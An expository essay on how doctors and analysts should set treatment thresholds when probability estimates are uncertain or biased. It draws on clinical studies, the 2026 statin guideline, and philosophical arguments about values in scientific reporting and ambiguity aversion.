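In Rothblum and Yona's example, the benefit of treatment is 19 times the harm, so the threshold is 5%, and the patient's predicted risk is 4%. If the prediction is accurate, the doctor should not treat. If it is too low, she may regret not treating. If she lowers her threshold to 3%, she will treat the patient and may regret that instead. Rothblum and Yona define regret as the net benefit she loses by using one threshold when another would have done better. They recommend the threshold that minimizes the largest possible regret.

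Suppose each predicted risk could be off by up to 7 percentage points. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% could then have a true risk of anything from 0 to 11%. With a benefit of 19 and a harm of 1, treating someone whose risk is 0 loses 1 unit on average, while failing to treat someone whose risk is 11% loses 1.2, so the doctor should treat. For a patient with a predicted risk of 3%, the true risk could be as high as 10%, and both possible losses are 1. The new threshold is therefore 3%, which matches Rothblum and Yona's general formula. It is below 5% because a risk can't be less than zero, so a prediction of 4% could be 7 points too low but only 4 points too high.

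If the estimated probabilities could be off by no more than 5 points, the doctor should keep the threshold at 5%, but if they could be off by 10, she should treat everybody. Thresholds close to 100% move up for the same reason, and those in the middle don't move. The adjustment is larger if she knows only the maximum average error, because the estimates for a few patients could be very wrong. With an average error of up to 7 points, she should treat almost everybody.

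Rothblum and Yona tested adjusted thresholds on data from two trials involving 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23% of whom had died within six months. When they fitted a model to only a small share of the patients, the adjusted thresholds gave better results than the ordinary ones. They also fitted a model that ignored whether patients had been short of oxygen before or at admission. This model was poorly calibrated for patients who had been, and at some thresholds using it was worse for them than using no model. Adjusting the thresholds removed almost all of that harm.

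When the researchers had plenty of data, adjusting the threshold for large errors made the decisions much worse, because the model was better than they had assumed. The doctor therefore has to know roughly how wrong her estimates could be, usually by comparing earlier estimates with what happened. The approach also guards against the worst case, which is more caution than someone concerned only with average results would want. But it leaves the patient's estimate at 4% and puts all of the precaution into the threshold, where other people can see it and argue with it.

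### How accurate doctors' own estimates are

Many medical probabilities come from a doctor's judgement rather than a calculator. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues surveyed American primary care practitioners in 2018 and 2019 for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021). They invited 723, and 553 answered every question. Most were doctors, and just over half were still in residency training.

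The survey described four patients. One was a 35-year-old smoker with a fever, a productive cough and reduced breath sounds, who might have pneumonia. Another was a 45-year-old woman with no symptoms or particular risk factors, who was due for a mammogram. The practitioners estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct ranges from published studies. The table gives the median estimates, with the panel's ranges in brackets.

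| Possible disease | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

All twelve median estimates were too high, and most of the error was already present before the test. For pneumonia and urinary infections, the practitioners started too high but adjusted their estimates fairly well once they had a result. They adjusted less well for the other two conditions. A negative mammogram should cut the odds of breast cancer by at least three-quarters, but the typical practitioner did not lower her estimate at all.

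One question could be answered without medical knowledge: if a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but is also positive in 5% of healthy people, how likely is someone who tests positive to have the disease? The median answer was 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because about 50 healthy people test positive for each sick person who does.

It is harder to say how many patients this harms. After a negative chest X-ray, 72.5% of the practitioners would still have prescribed antibiotics for the woman with the cough. Her real chance of pneumonia was then between 10% and 19%, and a doctor with a threshold of 10% would be right to prescribe. The survey had no question about thresholds, so its results can't distinguish doctors who overestimated the risk from those willing to treat at a low one. Morgan and colleagues think the overestimates probably contribute to overtreatment.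 They could not establish why practitioners overestimated, but comments from participants suggested that many do not think in probabilities when they see patients.

Experience did not help much. Fully trained physicians gave more accurate estimates than residents for breast cancer, with a median of 2% before the test, but less accurate ones for pneumonia, with a median of 85%.

*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul about six conditions. All 18 median estimates were too high, 13 of them by more than a factor of ten. For a woman about to have a routine smear test, the median estimate of her chance of cervical cancer was 5%, while the true figure was about 0.01%. The physicians came closest on COVID-19. They put a patient's chance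 of having it at 80% before the test and 99% after a positive one, while the correct figures were about 56% and 95%. Ataç and colleagues attribute this to up-to-date guidance from the health ministry.

Some of the answers that study counts as correct are doubtful. For example, the study gives the chance of COVID-19 after a negative test as 0.04%, which would require a test that missed fewer than one case in 1,000. But most of the gaps are too large for that kind of problem to explain.

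Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, suggest that doctors who are bad at stating probabilities may still be good at telling which patients to treat. They showed glaucoma specialists 50 simulated patients with raised eye pressure and asked only whether the specialists would recommend treatment. The researchers then calculated each patient's risk with a published equation and worked out the risk at which each specialist switched from no to yes. The average threshold for 56 specialists was a 23% chance of glaucoma within five years, but the most common thresholds were between 10 and 20%, close to the 10 to 15% that experts and decision analysts had recommended.

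That is mildly encouraging, though the specialists ranged from some who would have treated almost every patient to others who would have treated almost none. It also shows how two errors can cancel. A doctor who estimates every risk at twice its true value and also uses twice the proper threshold treats exactly the right patients. If she then learns to estimate risk accurately, her decisions will get worse until she lowers her threshold to the proper level.

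### Statins

When a patient has never had a heart attack or stroke, American doctors decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, partly by calculating the patient's chance of having one in the next ten years. From 2013 they calculated it with the pooled cohort equations, which turned out to overestimate the risk for many people.

The American Heart Association has since developed a new set of equations called PREVENT. *2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (Blumenthal, 2026) reports that they discriminate about as well as the old ones but are much better calibrated. For the same patient, they usually give a risk 40 to 50% lower. The American College of Cardiology's announcement of the guideline, *ACC/AHA Issue Updated Guideline for Managing Lipids, Cholesterol* (2026), describes this as the old equations overestimating risk by 40 to 50%, which understates the error. If the correct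 risk is 50% lower than the old estimate, the old estimate was twice the correct risk, a 100% overestimate.

The guideline's decision about the thresholds started from trials of statins in people without heart disease. The most common serious side effect is diabetes, mainly in people who are already close to having it. The guideline estimated the break-even risk, meaning the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke at which a statin would prevent as many of these events as it caused cases of diabetes. For a moderate dose, assumed to prevent 35% of heart attacks and strokes, the break-even risk was about 3%. Since 35% of 3% is about 1%, that implies roughly one extra case of diabetes for every 100 people treated for ten years. For a high dose, the break-even risk was about 7%.

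This calculation counts a case of diabetes as equal to a heart attack or stroke, though the writers acknowledge that they are not equal. Someone who thinks a heart attack or stroke is three times as bad as a case of diabetes would get a threshold of 1% for the moderate dose.

The 2013 guideline advised doctors to consider statins starting at a 5% risk. According to Blumenthal, its writers chose 5% rather than 3% because they suspected that the pooled cohort equations overestimated risk. The threshold was therefore partly a judgement about benefits and harms and partly an allowance for error in the equations. Better equations made the allowance unnecessary, and the 2026 guideline lowered the threshold to 3%.

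They also lowered the risk at which they firmly recommend a statin. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises the new categories, which compare with the old ones as follows:

| Advice | Ten-year risk, old equations | Ten-year risk, PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Consider a statin | 5% | 3% |
| Recommend a statin | 7.5% | 5% |

At the lower of the two levels, the change in the threshold almost offset the change in the equations. Among 70 million adults aged 40 to 75 whose eligibility depended on their calculated risk, 26 million were above 5% on the old equations and 25 million are above 3% on the new ones. The new guideline gives this similarity as one of the reasons for choosing 3%. It is a weaker reason than the trials, because if the old guideline covered too many people or too few, a threshold chosen to keep the number steady would preserve the mistake.

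*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many people each change affects. The study applied both guidelines to 24,199 participants in a national health survey, who represent about 180 million Americans aged 30 to 79. Their median ten-year risk was 6.0% on the old equations and 2.5% on the new ones. The study counted everyone who already took a statin or qualified for one.

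| Change from the 2018 guideline | Effect on the number taking or qualifying for a statin |
|---|---|
| New equations, with the threshold left at 7.5% | 10.4 million fewer |
| New equations, with the threshold lowered to 5% | 3.0 million fewer |
| New equations, counting everyone who may consider a statin | 20.8 million more |

Lowering the treatment threshold from 7.5% to 5% restored eligibility for 7.4 million of the 10.4 million people who would have lost it from the switch in risk equations. Two earlier studies had estimated that loss at 14 to 17 million.

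Different people also qualify now, because the old equations' error varied from person to person. If they had exactly doubled everyone's risk, halving the threshold would have left every decision unchanged. Even after allowing for the new thresholds, 13.5% of adults aged 40 to 75 moved to a lower risk category and 8.4% moved to a higher one. At the level where doctors firmly recommend a statin, the number of men fell by 3.5 million and the number of women rose by 0.6 million. The share of Black adults who reach that level fell by about 4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for adults overall. Unlike the new equations, the old ones took account of race, and they gave Black adults higher risks. Diao and colleagues worry that this could widen a gap in treatment, since Black Americans already die of heart disease at higher rates and are less likely to get statins when guidelines recommend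 them.

The increase of 20.8 million comes mainly from a new calculation of 30-year risk, which doctors now also make for patients aged 30 to 59. They may offer a statin if that risk is 10% or more, even if the ten-year risk is under 3%. Most people aged 40 to 59 meet that condition. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) describes a second study, which left out people already on treatment and found that nearly 25 million more adults could now consider a statin. This raised the eligible share of untreated adults without heart disease from 26% to 41%. In both studies, the choice of how many years to look ahead affected more people than correcting the equations did.

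### How researchers found the error

Researchers could tell the old equations were wrong because heart attacks and strokes are common and hospitals record them. The new PREVENT equations were fitted to data from about 3.3 million people and then checked against the outcomes of another 3.3 million.

A small group of patients may not show that a risk calculator is wrong. Suppose a calculator gives 20 people a 6% risk of a heart attack, and none of them has one. That would happen about 29% of the time if the true risk were 6% and about 54% of the time if it were 3%, so the result is very weak evidence of an error. If 1,000 people were given a 6% risk and the calculator were correct, doctors would expect about 60 heart attacks, give or take 15. If there were only 30, they could be confident that the calculator was wrong.

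The people must also resemble the patients whose risk the doctor wants to know. The Framingham score was inaccurate for British patients, and Rothblum and Yona's model was inaccurate for patients who had been short of oxygen. In both cases, researchers found the problem by looking at what had happened to patients of that kind.

Even with all these records, correction was slow. Guideline writers suspected in 2013 that the old equations overestimated risk, but did not replace them until 2026. A ten-year prediction takes ten years to check in full, although in a large group an error begins to show much sooner. Researchers can now test PREVENT in the same way, by counting how many of the people it gives a 5% risk go on to have a heart attack or stroke.

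## Whether the estimate stays free of the stakes

The practitioners who gave a patient an 80% chance of pneumonia, when the right figure was 25 to 42%, may not have known how common pneumonia is, or they may have known and given a high number because missing a case would be so bad. Better data would fix the first problem. The second is worse for the threshold approach, because the harm of a missed case would have raised the estimate before anyone compared it with a threshold.

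*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* offers fear as an explanation for the results of the survey by Morgan and colleagues. Suppose the practitioners knew the true probabilities but instead reported how inclined they were to act. Their stated odds would then be the true odds multiplied by the ratio of B to H. If the ratio is 16, a true probability of 20% (odds of 1 to 4) becomes a stated probability of 80% (odds of 4 to 1). Working backwards from the survey results, the paper gets ratios of about 16 for pneumonia, 17 for breast cancer and 21 for coronary artery disease. Older research on doctors' attitudes to pneumonia implies a ratio of about 15, which the paper presents as strong support for this explanation.

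If they are right, anyone who compares such a number with a treatment threshold counts the treatment's benefit and harm twice. Suppose a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, so that the threshold is 10%, and a patient has a 5% chance of disease. A doctor who multiplies the odds by nine will report 32%. A colleague who compares 32% with 10% will treat the patient, even though the true probability is below the threshold. She could use the inflated number correctly by treating only when it exceeds 50%, which corresponds to a true probability of 10%, but someone who reads only "32%" in the patient's notes wouldn't know to do that.

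The evidence for this explanation is thin. The formula can turn any overestimate into a cost ratio, whatever caused it, so the only support is the match for pneumonia. The same practitioners answered 95% instead of 2% when the survey asked about an unnamed disease affecting 1 person in 1,000, and it is hard to see how fear of missing that disease could explain the error. The paper says the idea needs testing.

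### Experiments on value-induced bias

A good test would change what is at stake while keeping the evidence the same. *Value-Induced Bias in Medical Decision Making* (Levy and Hershey, 2008) came close. Volunteers on the web, not doctors, imagined having a serious illness with two possible diagnoses. A treatment had the same "small probability" of success for both. One diagnosis was so serious that most people would want the treatment anyway, and the other made the choice a close call. Some volunteers, chosen at random, gave a numerical estimate of the "small probability" before they learned their diagnosis. The rest gave theirs afterwards, when they had a decision to justify.

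Among volunteers with the more serious diagnosis, the average estimate was the same whether they gave it before or after. In the close call, the estimates given afterwards were more closely tied to what people wanted. Volunteers who were keener on the treatment tended to put its chance of success higher.

The estimates shifted where people had a preference to support, not where the illness was worst. That is only partly reassuring, because a few percentage points change a decision only when it is close. The volunteers could also interpret the phrase "small probability" in many ways, whereas someone who had read "4%" would have found it harder to treat it as 10%.

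The volunteers who answered first had nothing to justify, which suggests recording the estimate before the estimator knows what depends on it, as a simple precaution. That would be difficult at an AI company, where everyone can work out what a high estimate would mean for the next release.

Preferences can also distort how people read evidence that comes with exact numbers. Miller, DeKay and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences*, gave 515 students a series of risky choices. In the medical version, students imagined being a doctor choosing between two treatments for a blood condition. In one pair, treatment A had a 26% chance of lengthening life by eight years and a 23% chance of shortening it by a year and a half. Treatment B had a 29% chance of lengthening life by five years and a 12% chance of shortening it by two. The students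 saw these facts one at a time and rated how strongly each fact, by itself, favoured A or B. The first fact strongly favoured A for some students and B for others.

The later ratings were biased towards whichever treatment had the early lead. On a nine-point scale, the bias averaged 0.4 points across five kinds of decision and nearly 0.6 in the medical one, though the differences between the kinds could be due to chance. The first fact also had a large effect on the final choice. In the medical version, the odds of choosing a treatment were about nine times as high when the first fact favoured it as when it favoured the other treatment. The bias shrank over four similar problems but didn't disappear, and in a further experiment it grew when the earlier facts stayed on the screen.

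This is related to value-induced bias but isn't the same thing. The students could see that the probability was 26%, but they misjudged how much it counted for. The order of the facts biased them, since the stakes were the same for everyone. But an analyst who estimates a probability from many pieces of evidence could misjudge how much each piece counts for, once she has a view about what ought to happen.

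Medical training does not seem to prevent this distortion. Miller and colleagues list *Physician and Medical Student Bias in Evaluating Diagnostic Information* (Wallsten, 1981) among the studies that found it in physicians. They also cite *Distorting the probability of treatment success to justify treatment decisions* (Levy and Hershey, 2006) as evidence that it occurs in members of the public making medical decisions and can lead to worse outcomes.

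### Whether doctors act on thresholds

Even an estimate unaffected by the stakes is of little use if doctors don't compare it with anything. In *How do physicians decide to treat*, Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014) tested whether they do. They showed 41 participants, all but two of them practising physicians, six written cases each. Three described a possible pulmonary embolism and three a leukaemia that might relapse. The researchers varied the treatment's benefit relative to its harm, but kept the probability of a clot at 50% in all three embolism cases.

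They also measured regret by having each participant move two sliders, one for how much they would regret failing to treat a patient who needed treatment and one for how much they would regret treating a patient who did not. Substituting the two answers for B and H in the usual formula gives a regret threshold. The regret thresholds in this table are based on the median ratio in each case.

| Benefit compared with harm | Embolism: would treat | Embolism: regret threshold | Leukaemia: would treat | Leukaemia: regret threshold |
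|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100% | 16% | 88% | 34% |
| Intermediate | 98% | 24% | 66% | 50% |
| Low | 39% | 51% | 20% | 67% |

Fewer participants chose to treat as the benefit fell relative to the harm, as the threshold model predicts. Djulbegovic and colleagues call this the first empirical evidence that the model can explain physicians' decisions. But almost any theory in which doctors care about benefits and harms would predict the same result.

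Participants often departed from expected utility. The counts in the paper imply that the ordinary formula recommended treatment in all six cases, even those in the bottom row, where most participants refused. Trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain this, because the instructions had told them the probability above which treatment was justified, and 71% said they were familiar with decision analysis.

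The ordinary formula matched 68% of the 246 decisions and the regret thresholds matched 76%. A dual-process model, which mixes the two, matched 85%. Its threshold is

p* × [1 + γ/(2(1−γ)) × (H₁/H₂) × (1 − B₁/H₁)]

Here p* is the ordinary threshold, H₂ is the harm according to published data, and B₁ and H₁ are the benefit and harm as the doctor feels them, measured by regret. The number γ runs from 0, for a doctor who relies wholly on analysis, to 1, for one who relies wholly on intuition. Suppose p* is 10%, γ is 0.5 and H₁ equals H₂. If missing a case feels one and a half times as bad as treating needlessly, the threshold falls to 7.5%. If it feels half as bad as treating needlessly, the threshold rises to 12.5%.

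The dual-process model had an advantage, because it used each participant's own regrets as well as the published data, and the researchers calculated γ from those same regrets. With 41 participants, the study is too small to tell us much about which model is true, but it does show that regret can affect the threshold. Participants who all knew that the chance of a clot was 50% still made different decisions as the balance of benefit and harm changed, which is how the method is supposed to work. But the researchers had supplied the 50%, so the study didn't test whether the same doctors' own estimates would have changed with the benefits and harms.

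De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, gave general practitioners in Switzerland and the United States short descriptions of patients who might have appendicitis or a streptococcal throat infection. They asked the doctors how likely the disease was and what they would do. The researchers took the correct answers from published clinical scores and analysed 287 questionnaires, each covering four patients.

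Only 29% of the doctors' probability estimates for appendicitis and 39% of those for throat infection were right, but their decisions matched the recommended one (do nothing specific, investigate or treat) in 68% of the appendicitis cases and 64% of the throat cases. Doctors treated someone who needed nothing, or did nothing for someone who needed treatment, in only 14 of 1,148 cases. De Alencastro and colleagues suggest that doctors rely on something other than probability, such as clinical judgement or the memory of a similar patient.

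The contrast between the doctors' decisions and their probability estimates is probably smaller than it looks. A doctor choosing among three actions is more likely to be right by chance than one choosing among six ranges of probability. The "correct" probabilities of appendicitis also came from hospital studies, where the figure was as high as 39% even for patients with the lowest score. The researchers concede that this is doubtless too high for general practice, so some of the doctors who "underestimated" may have been right about the kind of patients they see.

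### What a choice reveals about a threshold

If doctors can't state their thresholds, researchers can try to infer them from doctors' decisions. In 1983 Eisenberg and Hershey gave physicians written cases, asked for both a probability and a decision, and looked for the probability at which the decision changed. Boland and Lehmann left out the question about probability in their glaucoma study. They cite earlier evidence that the thresholds doctors state don't match the ones they act on, and that correcting doctors' probabilities may not change their decisions.

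*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of threshold in the same classes of postgraduate students, most of them qualified doctors. One question was how likely drug-resistant tuberculosis must be before a patient should get the longer and more toxic treatment for it. The students listed and discussed every harm of treating wrongly and of failing to treat, then divided 100 points among them. The points given to the harms of wrong treatment put the threshold between 50% and 61%. When students decided what to do for a series of described patients, the inferred threshold was 36%. The described patients also gave the lower threshold for isolating people who might have COVID-19.

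The 50% may not be the students' real view, nor the 36% a lapse from it. In every tuberculosis group, students had listed more harms of wrong treatment than of failure to treat, for example nine against five. People dividing points among the items on a list may give some to every item, so a longer list gets more points. Two classes discussed when to change a patient's HIV drugs. The class that listed four harms of changing wrongly and seven of failing to change got a threshold of 24%, while the class that listed seven and six got about 45%. These results are consistent with an effect of list length, but two classes are too few to prove it.

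The gap could also come from the students' probability estimates. Jacobs and colleagues measured the 36% against probabilities that four tuberculosis experts had agreed on. A student who thought resistance was more likely than the experts did would seem to start treatment too early by their figures, even if she applied a 50% threshold to her own estimates.

That ambiguity affects every threshold that researchers infer from choices. Suppose a doctor estimates every risk at twice its true value and treats when her estimate reaches 20%. Boland and Lehmann's method would give her a threshold of 10%, and Eisenberg and Hershey's would give 20%. She makes the same decisions whether she doubles risks out of ignorance or because she dreads missing a case. But 20% describes her values better if the cause is ignorance, and 10% does if it is dread, because the doubling then partly reflects her values.

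An inferred threshold sometimes doesn't reflect anyone's values. De Alencastro and colleagues found that Swiss doctors would give antibiotics for a sore throat without further tests only if the probability of infection was 100%, compared with 61% for American doctors. The researchers think the Swiss doctors were following guidelines that recommend a quick throat test however likely the infection is, so their threshold doesn't show that they considered antibiotics very dangerous.

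Interviews have the same problem. Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues (2023), in *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease*, talked to nine German primary care doctors about 26 patients. One doctor had seen a nurse with back pain who turned out to be having a heart attack and died. He said that with women who have similar symptoms, "I always think of the worst case." Another doctor had lost an 82-year-old patient after heart surgery that he thought she didn't need, and he now prefers to wait. Winkler and colleagues interpret both as changes in the threshold for referral, but the first doctor may also have come to believe that back pain in women is more often a heart attack than he had thought. His words fit both readings, and he might not be able to say which is true.

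For a doctor working alone, keeping the estimate separate from the stakes hardly matters. As long as she treats the right patients, nobody is worse off if some of her caution affects her estimate. The separation starts to matter when one person estimates the probability and another decides, as when a radiologist reports to a surgeon or an analyst to a minister.

### The argument that no estimate is free of values

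All of this concerns what people tend to do, and people's mistakes in applying a method are no objection to the method itself. Philosophers have argued about a separate question, whether even a perfectly unbiased scientist could keep values out of her report.

The modern argument starts with Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Rudner argues that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. How bad a mistake would be is a question of value, so he concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

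A radiologist finds a shadow on a patient's lung. Her hospital's form has two options, "possible cancer" for a probability of 10 to 50% and "probable cancer" for 50 to 90%. The surgeon will take a biopsy if she ticks "probable" and repeat the scan in three months if she ticks "possible". She thinks the chance of cancer is about 50%. On Rudner's account, she can't decide that the evidence is good enough for "probable" without some view on whether a needless biopsy is worse than a three-month delay.

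Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. On this view, the radiologist should cross out both phrases and write "45%". Jeffrey also argued that the same hypothesis can matter to many different decisions, and that a mistake does a different amount of harm in each. The radiologist's report might go to the surgeon, to the family doctor and to a researcher comparing scanners, so no single estimate of the harm from an error would fit them all.

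Rudner anticipated this. He would say that when she settles on 45%, she accepts another hypothesis, that the evidence supports 45%. She could be wrong about that too, and whether she has checked carefully enough again depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

The strength of this answer depends on what a probability is. If 45% is a fact about the evidence, the radiologist can be mistaken about it and has to decide when to stop checking. If it is her degree of belief, as it is in most medical decision theory, a defender of Jeffrey can say that she is reporting how confident she is, not accepting the 45%.

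Rudner is still right that the stakes should affect how hard the radiologist looks for evidence. Before writing her estimate, she could look up last year's scan or ask a colleague, and both are more worthwhile when the patient might have cancer than when he might have a bruised rib. But once she has looked, the stakes give her no reason to prefer 55% to 45%. If she takes proper account of whatever she finds, including when she finds nothing, the extra effort will make her estimates more accurate without making them higher or lower on average. It would bias them only if she looked for signs of cancer and ignored their absence.

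The hospital could also reward the radiologist with a score that depends only on her accuracy. Weather forecasters have long used one devised by Glenn Brier in 1950, in which the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If the radiologist believes the chance of cancer is 45% and says so, she expects a penalty of 0.2475. If she says 60% to be on the safe side, she expects 0.27. She expects the lowest penalty when she reports what she believes, whatever the surgeon does with the number. But the hospital can calculate the score only once it knows who had cancer, and no one could score a forecaster this way on a kind of attack that has never happened.

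### Earlier choices, coarse scales and hedged reports

Heather Douglas moved the argument to an earlier stage in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). By the time a scientist reports a probability, she has made many smaller decisions about methods, data and models. In one of Douglas's examples, a study of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same liver slides because some slides were borderline. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes dioxins look more dangerous than leaving them out. A regulator who receives only the final probability can't see how the pathologists classified those slides.

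The radiologist has the same problem. Her 45% might rest on a risk calculator that researchers fitted to old scans, and somebody had to decide which faint spots on those scans counted as nodules. Jeffrey would advise attaching a probability to each of those decisions as well and carrying it through to the final estimate. That works for a handful of decisions but not for hundreds, and people make many of them without noticing.

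But Douglas limits the role of values. In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), she allows them to help decide how much evidence is enough, but not to serve as evidence themselves. So she would object as firmly as Jeffrey to the analyst who wrote 3% instead of 1% with the deaths in mind, because the harm an epidemic would do is not evidence that one is coming.

A harder case for Douglas's rule is an analyst whose evidence fits any probability from 1% to 3%, and who picks 3% because understating the risk would be worse than overstating it. Her distinction seems to permit this. But the officials may have set a low threshold for the same reason, and then the deaths are counted twice, as before, once in the estimate and once in the threshold. The analyst could avoid this by reporting the whole range, or by telling the officials that she chose the cautious end.

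Katie Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), argues that value judgments enter at the last step, when scientists translate their beliefs into the terms policymakers ask for. Her main example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses a fixed scale of phrases in which "likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%. Scientists whose beliefs don't fit neatly into one category still have to choose one, and in doing so they judge which error would be worse.

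This is the strongest objection in the radiologist's case as it stands. If she were sure that her probability was 45%, "possible" would be the right box. But her estimate is more like "40 to 60%", which falls partly in each of two boxes. She could choose the box that covers more of her range, but that treats a needless biopsy and a delayed diagnosis as equally bad, much as choosing the threshold with the fewest errors did for ovarian tumours.

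The hospital could remove most of the problem by reporting a percentage instead of a category. Rounding 45.3% to 45% involves no significant moral judgement. Categories can make estimates of very small probabilities useless as well as value-laden. The lowest category on the climate panel's scale runs from 0 to 1%. An official with an action threshold of one in 1,000 couldn't tell from that category whether to act, because it includes probabilities both above her threshold, such as one in 200, and below it, such as one in a million.

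Gregor Betz defends the older ideal in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He accepts that a scientist who makes a bold claim on uncertain evidence takes a risk on other people's behalf. But he replies that she can make a weaker claim by giving a range, saying that something is possible without saying how probable, or stating what her conclusion depends on. If she hedges enough, he argues, her claim will be as certain as the everyday facts everyone relies on, and nobody needs to weigh errors before accepting it. The radiologist could write, "between 30 and 60%, judging from this scan alone".

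She still has to choose how wide to make the range, and 20 to 70% would be safer than 30 to 60%. Betz requires the claim to be beyond reasonable doubt, but people who worry more about a mistake may find more doubts reasonable. I think Betz's argument is stronger than this objection, if only because the remaining judgement is so much smaller. A wider range also doesn't favour a biopsy over a delay the way ticking "probable" does.

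The drawback is that a hedged report may not settle the decision. If the surgeon would do a biopsy at any probability above 10%, he would go ahead whether she wrote "between 30 and 60%" or "between 20 and 70%". If his threshold is 50%, neither range is enough for him to decide, because each includes probabilities above and below 50%.

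## How to decide when the probability is only a range

A surgeon whose threshold is 50% needs a further rule to act on a report of "between 30 and 60%", because that range falls on both sides of his threshold. Suppose a doctor has a threshold of 10%, because the benefit of treatment is nine times its harm. A study in general practice found the disease in 2% of patients with her patient's symptoms, a hospital study found it in 30%, and she can't tell which group her patient belongs to. She needs a further rule too. Economists call this uncertainty about the probability itself "ambiguity".

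Suppose also that the treatment reduces any patient's health by 1 unit and completely cures the disease, which would otherwise reduce it by 10. B is then 9 and H is 1, as before. The table shows the patient's average loss of health.

| | If the probability is 2% | If the probability is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 1 | 1 |
| Do not treat | 0.2 | 3 |

Treating him is a mistake with a loss of 0.8 if the general practice study applies, and not treating him is a mistake with a loss of 2 if the hospital study applies.

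### Averaging over the range

Under expected utility, the doctor decides how likely each study is to apply and averages their probabilities accordingly. If she thinks they are equally likely to apply, the average is 16%. Without treatment the patient would lose 1.6 units on average, so she should treat him. The width of the range doesn't affect this decision, so she should also treat a patient whose probability is known to be exactly 16%, or one whose probability is between 12% and 20% with the same average.

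The decision depends on the weights. If she gives the hospital study only a 20% chance of applying, the average falls to 7.6% and she should not treat. She should treat once that chance reaches two in seven, or about 29%.

The average can be on one side of the threshold even when the true probability is more likely to be on the other. Suppose she thinks any probability from 2% to 30% is possible, and that it is as likely to be between 3% and 6% as between 12% and 24%. She then believes the true figure has a 59% chance of being below 10%, and her median is 7.7%. But the high values pull the average up to 10.3%, just above the 10% threshold, so she should treat. If an analyst gave her only the median, she would wrongly decide not to treat.

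The width of the range matters when she decides whether to find out more. Suppose local records would show which of the two equally likely studies applies. Without the records, she treats and the patient loses 1 unit. With them, she treats only if the probability is 30%, so the average loss is (0.2 + 1)/2, or 0.6. Checking the records therefore reduces the average loss by 0.4 units per patient. If the range were 12% to 20%, she would treat whatever the records showed, so checking them would not reduce the loss.

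The width of the range does not change the value of a test for the disease itself. For any patient with an average probability of 16%, the test described earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a harm of 0.05, would be about 0.48 units better than treating without a test. A wide range is instead a reason to investigate the probability, and that investigation will also help with the next patient.

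The usual objection is that the doctor may have no good grounds for her weights. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, finds averaging appealing only when the decision-maker has a credible basis for a probability distribution. A defender of expected utility can reply that the doctor can't avoid weights by refusing to state them. If she treats, she is acting as though the hospital study had at least a 29% chance of applying, and she may as well ask herself whether she believes that. But she could treat for some other reason, without holding any belief about that chance.

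### Ambiguity aversion

Many people dislike not knowing a probability. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, they would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two colors, even though they have no reason to think red is less likely in the second urn. In *Treatment decisions under ambiguity*, Berger, Bleichrodt and Eeckhoudt (2013) worked out that this aversion makes doctors more inclined to treat when the diagnosis is ambiguous and less inclined to treat when the effect of the treatment is ambiguous.

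Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, set out the calculation using a model by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji. If μ is the chance that the higher probability is correct, the value of an option is

V = μ·φ(EU at the higher probability) + (1−μ)·φ(EU at the lower probability)

EU is the option's expected utility, and φ is a function that gives extra weight to low values of EU. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

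For example, the doctor could square each average loss in the table before weighting it. Treatment then scores 1 whichever study applies, and no treatment scores either 0.04 or 9. She should treat if the hospital study has more than about an 11% chance of applying, rather than the 29% needed without squaring. At an 11% chance, the patient's average probability of disease is 5%, so her aversion has halved the threshold. The patient in the example gets the treatment with or without squaring, but if she gave the hospital study only a 20% chance, he would get it only with squaring.

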